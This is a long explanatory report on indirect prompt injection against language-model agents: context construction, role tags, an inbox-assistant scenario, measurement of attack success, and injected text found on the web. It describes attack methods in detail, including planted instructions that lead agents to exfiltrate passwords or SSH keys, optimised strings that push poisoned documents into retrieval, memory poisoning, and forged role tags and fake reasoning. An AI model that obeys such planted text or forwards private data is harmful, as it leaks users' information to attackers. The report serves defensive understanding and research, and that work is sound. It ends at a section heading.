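# Context length, indirect prompt injection and limits on what AI agents may do

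## What indirect prompt injection is and how an agent's context is built

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email, shared document or code comment, where the model may read them while doing a task for someone else. If the model follows them, the attacker has steered the software without typing anything into it or having an account on it. This mattered less when language models only answered questions. Developers have since connected them to mailboxes, browsers and file systems, where following one planted sentence can mean sending a private document to a stranger.

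The term "indirect prompt injection" dates from February 2023. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work on prompt injection assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. Once an application fetches outside text and gives it to the model, a third party can supply the prompt. They built a test application on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and keeping notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email got the model to read the address book and forward the same email to the contacts in it, so that the message could spread from assistant to assistant like a computer worm. They also attacked a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by putting instructions in the HTML comments of a page open in the user's browser, where a reader would not see them.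 These demonstrations showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it does.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the user writes the hostile text, for instance by telling a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and print them out. In an indirect injection, someone else writes it, and the user is usually among the victims. An indirect injection can also arrive in the user's own message, so the channel doesn't always show which kind it is. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website adds a hidden prompt to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT.

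People often use "jailbreaking" for all of this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety policies, from prompt injection, which means getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The two can overlap, since injected text may contain a jailbreak. But many injections involve nothing that a safety policy forbids. Forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary task for a mail assistant, and it is a problem only when the request comes from someone who shouldn't be giving the assistant instructions.

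### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer, its position in the model's vocabulary, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent. The *context* is all the text the model receives for one response: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool results. The *context window* is the largest context a model accepts, measured in tokens. The tokens the model writes also count towards this limit.

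Two parties, the operator and the user, may legitimately instruct the model. The operator is the developer running the system and gives the model standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, which usually come first in the context. The user makes the requests. Instructions from either party are *trusted instructions*. Text that anyone else could have written or altered is *untrusted content*.

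Developers wrap each part of the context in role tags, special tokens that mark where the part begins and ends and where it came from. OpenAI's (2025) format guide for its open-weight gpt-oss models lists five roles, from highest to lowest priority in a conflict: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. In this format, what most people call the system prompt goes into the developer role. Other developers' models use different tokens, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) had to record the tag pairs separately for each model it tested.

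OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives tool messages and quoted text the lowest rank, "No Authority", by default. A model should therefore ignore instructions in them unless someone of higher rank has delegated authority to that text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats tool results, search results and shared documents similarly. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but decide what to do based on guidance from the operator and user.

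These statements describe what the companies want, but the tags do not enforce them. A database can take a command and a customer's data through separate channels, so that the data never runs as a command. The chat models in common use have only one channel. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's whole input as a single continuous stream of tokens, and the tags are more tokens in that stream. Whether the model treats text according to its tags depends on its training.

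Untrusted content often gets into the stream through *retrieval*, the step in which an application looks up outside text and copies it into the context. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write the step as a formula:

P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

Here, I is the user's instruction, f(I) is the instruction the application builds from it, C is the retrieved content, T is a template with a slot for that content, and P is the finished prompt. In the paper's example, the user asks for a summary of a news page about an injured rugby player. The attacker, who controls only C, has added a sentence to the page with an instruction to promote an antivirus program called AntiV. The application pastes the page into its template, and GPT-4 receives P and returns a decent summary that ends with an advertisement for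 AntiV.

### The agent loop and an inbox assistant

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools and reads their results. In the cycle Bolin describes, the surrounding program sends the context to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The old context is an exact prefix of the new one, so nothing is lost between steps. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. If the context grows past a set threshold, the Codex program compacts it, replacing it with a shorter representation of the conversation. Until then, a web page that the agent opened at its third step is still in the context at its fortieth.

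Suppose a company, the operator, runs an assistant that manages people's email. The operator's program gives the model three tools: `read_mail` fetches messages, `find_contact` searches the address book, and `send_mail` sends a message to any address. The tools' credentials give access to the entire mailbox, including old messages. The assistant therefore has broad *tool privilege*, which is what an agent's tools and credentials let it read, change or send.

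One morning the user asks for a summary of the new mail and a list of what needs an answer. The program assembles a first context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request. The model responds with a call to `read_mail`, which is just a piece of text in a fixed format naming the tool and its arguments. The program fetches three new messages, appends them under a tool tag, and sends the entire sequence back to the model. The context now holds the following, in this order:

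| Part of the context | What it holds | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions; descriptions of the three tools | The operator |
| Request | Summarise the new mail and list what needs an answer | The user |
| Tool call | `read_mail`, new messages only | The model |
| Tool result, first message | A colleague moves a meeting to Thursday | The colleague, or whoever controls that account |
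| Tool result, second message | A trade newsletter | The publisher, and anyone whose text the publisher reprints |
| Tool result, third message | A query about an invoice and, below it, an instruction to forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address | Anyone who knows the user's email address |

The first two rows are trusted instructions and the last three are untrusted content. The model's tool call is harmless here because the model wrote it before any of the mail came in. The same can't be assumed of its next output, which the model will write with the mail in its context.

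If the model ignores the attacker's instructions, that next output is the summary, and the loop ends. If it follows them, it calls `read_mail` again to find the password-reset email, and then calls `send_mail` with the attacker's address. The `send_mail` call looks like one the user might have wanted, and a program with no further checks will carry it out. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called *exfiltration*. The model may still write a good summary afterward, and then the user has no reason to suspect anything.

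An *encounter* occurred when the third message entered the context, and it would have counted as one even if the model had ignored the instruction. The model then complied. The *compliance rate* is the share of encounters in which the model does what the planted text says. It is above zero at least partly because, as Ye and colleagues found, models identify the speaker by how a text sounds as well as by its tag.

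### What studies count as success

Most experiments report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. Studies differ widely in what they count as achieving it.

Studies define a successful attack differently. Yi and colleagues judge only the model's written response, so they count the advertisement in the rugby summary as a success. By that measure, GPT-4 had an ASR of 31%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model outputs the planted tool call with the attacker's string in it, although the call is a dummy and has no effect. In Ye and colleagues' study, an agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page, and an attack succeeded when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Standard injections succeeded in 0–2% of trials on most of the models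 and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. The 31% and the 2% alone don't show how much models improved between the two studies, because an agent that would insert an advertisement might still refuse to upload secrets.

Studies of tool calls also differ in how exact a call must be to count as a successful attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool on its next turn, with every numerical argument right and the text arguments nearly identical to the target. Forwarding the password email to a mistyped address would count as a failure. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) counts any response that includes a call to the attacker's tool as a success. The paper also reports that requiring every mandatory argument to be present reduced the measured gap between two versions of one attack on Llama-3.1-8B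 by a fifth, from 53.3 to 42.6 percentage points.

Partial compliance is harder still to score. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging procedures to the same 14,560 runs of an agent. They nearly agreed on full successes, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but with partial compliance included, one gave 7.6% and the other 12.6%. Under the first procedure, untrusted content reached the model in another 21.6% of runs without resulting in either full success or partial compliance.

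Repeated attempts change the figures even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a percentage counts single answers or requests that succeeded at least once in several tries, and injection studies should do the same. If one planted email works 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent emails works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For a small open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* puts the ten-attempt success rate at 99.8% without a warning in the prompt and 99.5% with one. The attacker's effort also matters. An *adaptive attack*, which is designed or optimised against the defence being tested, is generally a better test of that defence than a stock phrase.

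An ASR can also be above zero with no attack at all. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injection in long inputs, therefore includes runs without any planted text, and in one paper-review test the model still produced the attacker's preferred result 3% of the time. A model can also resist the attack but fail the user's task, or carry out both the attack and the task, so *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores the two separately. The inbox assistant that leaks a password email and writes a good summary would be scored as completing both.

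### Three factors

All of these experiments put the planted text in front of the model on purpose. Their success rates therefore describe what happens after an encounter. How often a deployed system has one is a separate matter, as is how much harm follows. Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, and for injection the combination can take this form:

expected harm per task = P(encounter) × P(follow, given encounter) × the damage the agent's permissions allow

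Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 of the inbox assistant's tasks brings in a planted instruction, the model follows 2% of those instructions, and a leaked password email costs its owner $10,000. The expected harm is 0.002 × 0.02 × $10,000, or 40 cents per task, and a service that handles 100,000 tasks a day should expect four leaks a day. If the operator withholds `send_mail` whenever the user has only asked for a summary, the worst the third message can do is distort the summary, which might cost $50. The expected harm then drops to a fifth of a cent per task, even though the model still follows 2% of planted instructions.

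Context length can affect the first two factors. A longer context has room for more text by more authors, which raises the chance that one of them is hostile. It may also change how the model responds to a planted instruction, but only experiments can show in which direction. Context length does not change the reach of `send_mail`. Permissions set this third factor, and the usual rule is *least privilege*, which means that a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

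The factors are not fully independent. `read_mail` is itself a permission, and without it the assistant would never have read the third message, so permissions also affect whether an agent encounters an injection. A longer context can increase the damage, since it tends to hold more private text that a single `send_mail` call could leak. One successful injection can also lead to another. Greshake and colleagues got a model to save part of an attack in its long-term notes, and the model was compromised again when it read those notes in a new session.

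The compliance rate also depends on what the attacker asks for. Strictly, one should take each harmful action *a* separately, and add up:

expected harm per task = P(encounter) × Σₐ P(model does *a*, given encounter) × damage(*a*)

with the damage at zero for any action the permissions rule out. (This treats the damages as additive, which seems close enough.) The short form is fine for seeing what a longer context or a missing tool would change. It goes wrong when someone fills it in with a compliance rate from one kind of attack and the damage from another, say the rate at which models slip adverts into summaries and the cost of a stolen password.

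## How a longer context takes in more text that attackers can write

The inbox assistant's system prompt and the user's request stay the same length while it works, but the amount of email in its context grows. Each message it reads may contain an injected instruction, and such instructions can also arrive through sources other than email.

| Route | Who can write the text |
|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment, review or advert there |
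| Email | Anyone who knows the address |
| Documents | Anyone who shares a file with the user or can edit a shared one |
| Code repositories | Contributors, people who report bugs, and the authors of any library the code uses |
| Tool results | Anyone whose words the tool returns, such as the sender of a calendar invitation |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher, if the operator installed someone else's tool |
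| Memory | Whoever wrote the text from which the agent made its notes |
| Messages from other agents | Whoever wrote what those agents read |

An agent's memory and messages from other agents can also contain text that originally came from an attacker. If an agent reads a poisoned page and passes a summary to another agent, the attacker's request can look like part of the second agent's task. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack through a model's data or tools may work without any input from the user. For example, an assistant that sorts mail overnight reads whatever has arrived, including any email from an attacker.

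### How much text fits

When Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection in early 2023, the model behind ChatGPT accepted about 4,000 tokens. By 2025 several commercial models accepted about a million. If an email takes 500 tokens, the older context window holds at most eight emails and the newer one 2,000.

A longer context also lowers the share of text that is trusted. Suppose the inbox assistant's instructions, tool descriptions and request take up 3,000 tokens, and each email takes up about 500. With three emails in the context, two thirds of the text is trusted. With 200 emails, about 3% is. The smaller share may or may not make the model more likely to obey injected instructions, but many more people have had a chance to write something it reads.

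An agent's chance of encountering an injected prompt is better measured by the number of items in its context that outsiders could have written than by the number of tokens. A coding agent that loads a million tokens of its own company's code has a very long context with few outside authors, while an agent that reads forty product reviews has a short context with forty outside authors.

### The chance of at least one encounter

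Let *p* be the probability that one such item contains a planted instruction. The item is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the items are independent of each other, all *n* of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so

P(at least one encounter) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

While *np* is small, the risk is close to *np*, so reading twice as much roughly doubles it. As *np* grows, the risk levels off towards 1.

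The best available figure for *p* on the open web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They verified planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion URLs, which makes *p* about 8 in a million. An agent that reads 1,000 pages drawn at random has a 0.8% chance of encountering at least one page with planted instructions. The chance rises to 7.7% for 10,000 pages and 55% for 100,000.

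At 2,000 tokens a page, a million-token window holds 500 pages, which gives a chance of 0.4%. The 55% chance for 100,000 pages applies to one agent over many tasks, or to all of a company's agents in a day. If 8 in a million is the right *p*, a longer window adds only slightly to the very small risk within a single task.

The pages that most agents read are far from independent. The 9,676 affected pages sit on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly one website). An agent that reads 1,000 pages of one randomly chosen site has about an 11-in-a-million chance that the site is affected at all, but if it is, the agent may encounter the same planted sentence on page after page. Agents also don't pick sites at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and a concentration between ranks 100,000 and one million. Job listings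 and shopping sites had raised rates even among some popular sites, so an agent that screens job adverts has a higher *p* than one that checks flight times.

The search also missed some planted instructions. It looked for 3,963 known phrases, mostly ways of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Two reviewers then discarded tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, which left 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in the crawl. A planted instruction in another language, in an image, behind a login or in unfamiliar wording would not have matched. A site can also show its planted text only to AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl's software, a page without it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

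The count is too high for some agents, however. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 instructions were in HTTP headers, the fields that a web server sends ahead of a page. An agent whose browsing tool returns only the text of the page never receives those instructions.

A targeted attacker changes the calculation more than any of this. Whoever wrote the third email in the inbox example could send it straight to the target instead of waiting for an agent to find it. For that inbox, *p* is close to 1 for one particular message, and the average over the web is irrelevant. Context length still matters a little. An assistant that reads only the ten newest messages will see the attacker's email only if it is among them when the user asks, while one that reads the last 2,000 will see it at almost any time.

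### What the planted text is for

To study what instructions people plant, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They searched those engines directly for the suspicious phrases, so the additions don't show how common such text is. One instruction can have several aims, so the counts below overlap.

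| Aim | Instructions | Pages | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | Return a long string of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 3,358 | Do not train on this text |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | Give only a positive review |
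| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Site owners who don't want AI systems taking their content wrote much of this text, and calling them attackers would be an exaggeration. In the Common Crawl part, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions. Another 18% were in content that others had published on a platform, such as job adverts, and 2% were in user comments and similar content. The operators' text still counts as planted, since it is meant to steer a model against the wishes of the person using it. But an agent that returns random numbers does much less harm than one that leaks a password.

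The risk of theft is far lower than the 55%. Even if all ten data-theft pages had come from the crawl, an agent reading 100,000 random pages would have less than a 0.1% chance of encountering one.

A person looking at an affected page would seldom notice anything wrong. About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments in the code, and data meant for search engines. The rest were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026, only 236 of 4,608 instructions were visible. Another 2,703 were hidden, most often because the text was nearly the same colour as the background or another element covered it. Most of the others were gone. But planted text can stay up for a long time. The Internet Archive had copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained an instruction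 then.

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often models follow such instructions. They took 100 distinct instructions, each with a page on which it appeared, then gave 13 models each page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML code, 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% for the server's raw response with its headers. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. The commercial models with undisclosed sizes followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs.

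Their explanation is that converting to plain text removes the signs that something was hidden. A white-on-white sentence looks suspicious in HTML but normal once a program has stripped the formatting. However, HTML and raw responses are long, and they overflowed some models' context windows. About 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw ones ended in an error, which counts as not following the attacker. Leaving those runs out raises the rate at which models followed the attacker in HTML only to about 1.4%, so the advantage over plain text seems real. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but obeyed it anyway.

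Multiplying this 1.6% by 8 in a million gives about one obeyed instruction for every eight million random pages. I would not rely on the exact number, because the sample weighted rare and common wordings equally, and summarising a page is simpler than most agent work.

### Live attacks in 2026

Security companies have since described planted text that was plainly criminal. In April 2026 Google reported that the number of malicious instructions in its scans of Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't give the counts. Most of what Google found looked like pranks, experiments or attempts to promote a business, and the few attempts at data theft were crude. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so this scan and the one by Khodayari and colleagues both miss most of it.

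*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, describes a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount that contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI advert checker to approve it. The article also describes twelve other cases, including pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or delete a database. In telemetry from Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block such attacks, requests for irrelevant output were the most common, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%, but the article gives no totals. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the advert checker had worked against a deployed system.

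Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another vendor, Zscaler, found two campaigns and tested them on its own agent. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Four of 26 models made the payment. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models rated it as legitimate when they saw it alone, but none did when the agent also had the real site for comparison. Extra text from a reliable source can therefore help a model.

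### Getting planted text retrieved

An agent with access to a million documents reads only some of them. In a common design, software converts the query and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then copies into the context only the *K* documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. The agent never sees planted text in documents that rank lower.

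Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that many earlier experiments skipped the retrieval step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when the latest email was the attacker's. They tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether it was among the top five results. Without special preparation, the malicious document never reached the top five, because a paragraph about ignoring all other information doesn't resemble anything people search for.

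They then split the planted text into two parts: *D*, the instruction itself, and *x*, a short string in front of it whose only job is to raise the document's rank. The attacker wants to maximise

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x ‖ D))

where *q* is the expected query, *E* is the embedding model, ‖ joins two texts, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. The document gets in if f(x) beats the similarity of the *K*th-best legitimate document.

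To find *x*, the attack starts with every token equally likely at each of ten positions. It draws 5,000 random strings, scores them with f, and keeps the best fifth. It then shifts the probabilities at each position towards the tokens that were frequent there in the kept strings, and draws again. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost as little as $0.21 per query. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals or to the other documents.

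On seven of the collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the document into the top five almost every time. On two harder ones, strings of about 15 tokens usually had a success rate above 80%. Copying the query in front of the instruction did much worse, with a success rate of around 20% on one of the two. In Chang and colleagues' end-to-end test of a system with several agents, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic. In over 80% of trials, a single poisoned email led GPT-4o to send out SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines.

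The attacker has to guess the query and the embedding model. A string built for one small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's embedding model, although strings built for OpenAI's model did so an average of 74% of the time across the models tested. The attack is also harder when legitimate documents closely match the query. In the largest collection, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded.

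A longer context window allows a larger *K*. The main experiments used *K* = 5. With room for 50 or 500 results, the planted document has to beat only the 50th-best or 500th-best legitimate one. The ranking rule implies that this makes the attack easier, but Chang and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

Some agents have no such barrier. The inbox assistant's `read_mail` fetches new messages whatever they are about, so the attacker's email enters the context without any optimised string. Web search does rank its results, but the attackers in both campaigns Zscaler reported manipulated the rankings to raise their sites.

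### Agents that stop before the planted text

An agent can also miss planted text by finishing its task before reaching it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 office tasks, such as finding and summarising a report, with an instruction planted in one of the first five tool results. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's address, file path or other target appeared in a call to a tool that takes actions. The success rate fell from 60% when the instruction was in the first result to 0% when it was in the fourth.

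It would be easy to conclude that models resist instructions that arrive late. But Rashidi also recorded how many tools the agent called in each run, and from the second position on, most runs ended before the agent got to the planted text. Dividing the successes by the runs that got that far gives the compliance rate:

| Position of the planted text | Successes in 20 runs | Runs that reached it | Compliance rate |
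|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% |

These samples are too small to show whether the compliance rate falls with position. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 84% for 12 out of 18 runs, and from about 8% to 64% for 2 out of 7. One of the two successes in the third row is doubtful, because the agent called the tool with the planted text first instead of third. No task needed a fourth tool call, so the agent reached the last two positions only when it made more than the planned three.

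Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the instructions at any position. When the instruction was in the first result, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so only the other 11 are evidence that it resists such instructions.

Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. That works for tasks an agent can finish after one or two results. An agent that needs forty results has to read the later ones too, so stopping early will not protect it.

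### Text that stays

An agent's context carries over from step to step, so a single poisoned page gives the attacker many chances. An agent that opens the page at its third step and stops at its fortieth produces 37 more outputs with the attacker's text in its context, unless the program compacts the context first. If each output carried an independent 1% chance of compliance, the chance of the agent complying at least once would be about 31%. The outputs aren't independent, since a model that ignored a sentence once will probably ignore it again, but a test that ends after one output can't detect compliance in later ones.

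Memory extends this beyond a single run. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, built a simulated email assistant that keeps information from one session to the next. The assistant reads one malicious email, once. Up to 100 harmless sessions follow, and then the user mentions something sensitive, such as their income in a question about tax. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all the personal details in that message to the attacker. An automated search improved the malicious emails over as many as 40 rounds, and the researchers then tested the best ones on new cases. After 100 sessions, the success rates were:

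| How the assistant keeps past sessions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that the assistant updates with a tool | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a separate model extracts from each turn | 80% | 85% |
| Pieces of old conversation, retrieved by similarity | 85% | 80% |
| The conversation history itself, dropping the oldest text when the window is full | 100% | 60% |

The attacker in these tests knew the assistant's system prompt and memory design, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one. They also vary a lot. When Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions and repeated the test 20 times with the conversation-history design, 14 repeats reached 100% and the other six were much lower.

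The extracted facts are the most informative case for agents that summarise their own contexts, because a model had rewritten each turn as short statements. The attacker's instruction still survived often enough for the attack to work at least 80% of the time. Compaction may therefore also preserve planted text, reworded so that it no longer looks like an email from a stranger. Stored text can even gain authority, because assistants often load memories into the system prompt, which models treat as a source of trusted instructions.

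An attacker who wants to use memory faces the retrieval problem again, since many systems load only the records that match the current question. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *InjecMEM* by filling the planted record with words typical of a topic, such as symptoms and treatments when the topic is health. After a single interaction with the attacker, the agent retrieved the record for at most 35.4% of later questions on its topic. The attack success rate reached 76.6%, but the attacker needed access to the model's weights to compose the text.

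In the conversation-history design, the planted email stays in the context window until newer text pushes it out. If each email is 500 tokens long, eight more are enough to push it out of a 4,000-token window, but a million-token window keeps it until about 2,000 more have arrived.

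## Why models confuse text they read with instructions they were given

A language model can act on a request in an email even when nobody is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which Microsoft's Phi-3-medium acted as an email client. The system prompt told it to summarise emails and never to answer requests in them. In one email, a colleague called Daniel, who was planning a team event, asked for a reply with the subject "Confirm". The user had asked only for a summary. The model had both the system prompt and the email in its context, but it followed Daniel's request and called the function for sending mail, with the reply addressed to him.

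### From tokens to a tool call

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The token "send" has the same embedding whether the operator typed it in the system prompt or a stranger typed it in an email. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared published system prompts with 50,000 messages from chat users. Depending on the tokenizer, 62–82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the users' messages. The model also receives each token's position in the sequence, but the position doesn't indicate who wrote the token.

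The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* updates the numbers at one position by adding up information from the positions before it. Pant and colleagues split this sum by the origin of the text. For a position *c*, the update is

Σ α(c, j) · W h(j) over trusted positions j + Σ α(c, j) · W h(j) over untrusted positions j

Here h(j) is the current list of numbers at position j, α(c, j) is the weight that position c gives to position j, and W is a matrix of learned numbers, the same on both sides of the plus sign. The model computes all of this as a single sum, with no record of which terms belong on which side.

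After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, including the one that would start a `send_mail` call. The model must give some attention weight to the untrusted emails, or it couldn't summarise them. It never looks up who wrote a token, so it can rely only on what it learned in training.

Role tags go through the same steps, and *Same Bytes, Different Authority* measured how much authority they carry. An attacker can type the text of a role tag into a web page or email. A setting in the server's tokenizer determines whether the model receives those characters as the single reserved token that marks real turns or as several ordinary word pieces. In this experiment, the forged text closed the tool result and opened a new system turn containing the attacker's instruction. Encoding the same forged tags as ordinary pieces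 instead of reserved tokens lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. A control with the same number of extra tokens ruled out length as the cause.

On the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points. That model recognised the forged turn from its wording while reasoning, and the difference grew to 50 points when the researchers suppressed the reasoning. The tokenizer setting is therefore worth having, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration lists as special. It misses tokens that mark tool output in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

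### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

People often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a customer typed, for example `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '...'`. A customer who types a quotation mark and then a second command can make the database run that second command. The standard fix is a *parameterised query*, in which the program first sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out what the command will do. The database receives the name only after that, and compares it with its records no matter what characters the name contains.

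The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people about defences. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls systems built on language models "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

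SQL injection and prompt injection have the same origin, since in both a program mixes its own commands with untrusted text. But parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by relying on SQL's grammar, which lets the database fix the structure of a command before any data arrives. English has no grammar that allows this. The sentence "Please reply by Friday" can be information or a command, depending on whether the program reading it is meant to summarise mail or answer it.

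A database also never needs the customer's name to affect which command it runs, but the inbox assistant's list of messages that need an answer has to depend on what the messages ask for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing (2025)* concludes more generally that if a model is to act on data, the data must influence its later outputs. A placeholder that kept emails from affecting the model's output would also make the assistant useless.

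### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model that follows a planted sentence may have represented it as text from a tool and obeyed anyway, or it may have represented it as something the user said. The model's output alone doesn't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues looked at its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each token.

The researchers trained *role probes*, simple classifiers that take the activations at one token and estimate which role the token belongs to. For training data, they took passages of web text and wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could learn only from the tags. In ordinary chat logs, text in user tags usually also sounds like a user, so a probe could have learned either cue. The researchers call the probability that a probe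 assigns to the user role "Userness".

They then gave the models text whose style didn't match its tags. In a conversation about gardening, passages of the model's private reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The team repeated the test with 200 real conversations on four open models. Text that users had written still had a Userness of 76–88% inside tool tags, and its score for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

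These scores also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a secret file. Some templates labeled the text as coming from the user, and others imitated the chat format of a different model. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that labeled the text as coming from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

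The wording of the templates varied along with Userness, so a template might have worked for some other reason, such as sounding more urgent. But the link between Userness and success also held among the templates that claimed to come from the user, which makes this explanation less likely. A second experiment gives better evidence about cause. In it, the attacker adds fake reasoning, in the style of the model's own, to justify the request. On harmful chat requests, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%.

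When another model rewrote the fake reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's average score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. The models' real reasoning scored 68%, less than the forgeries in their original style. In the test with the file of secrets, adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model. The probes need access to a model's activations, so the scores come only from open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. But the forgeries also worked on 17–52% of harmful chat requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

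Tags had little effect in the probe experiments, where they contradicted the style of the text. Forged tags added as much as 66 points in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, where the tags and the wording both pointed to a trusted speaker. Both results are consistent with the model inferring the speaker from several cues, including the tag. The attacker controls the wording and, on a badly configured server, some of the tags too.

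### Shortcuts that training rewards

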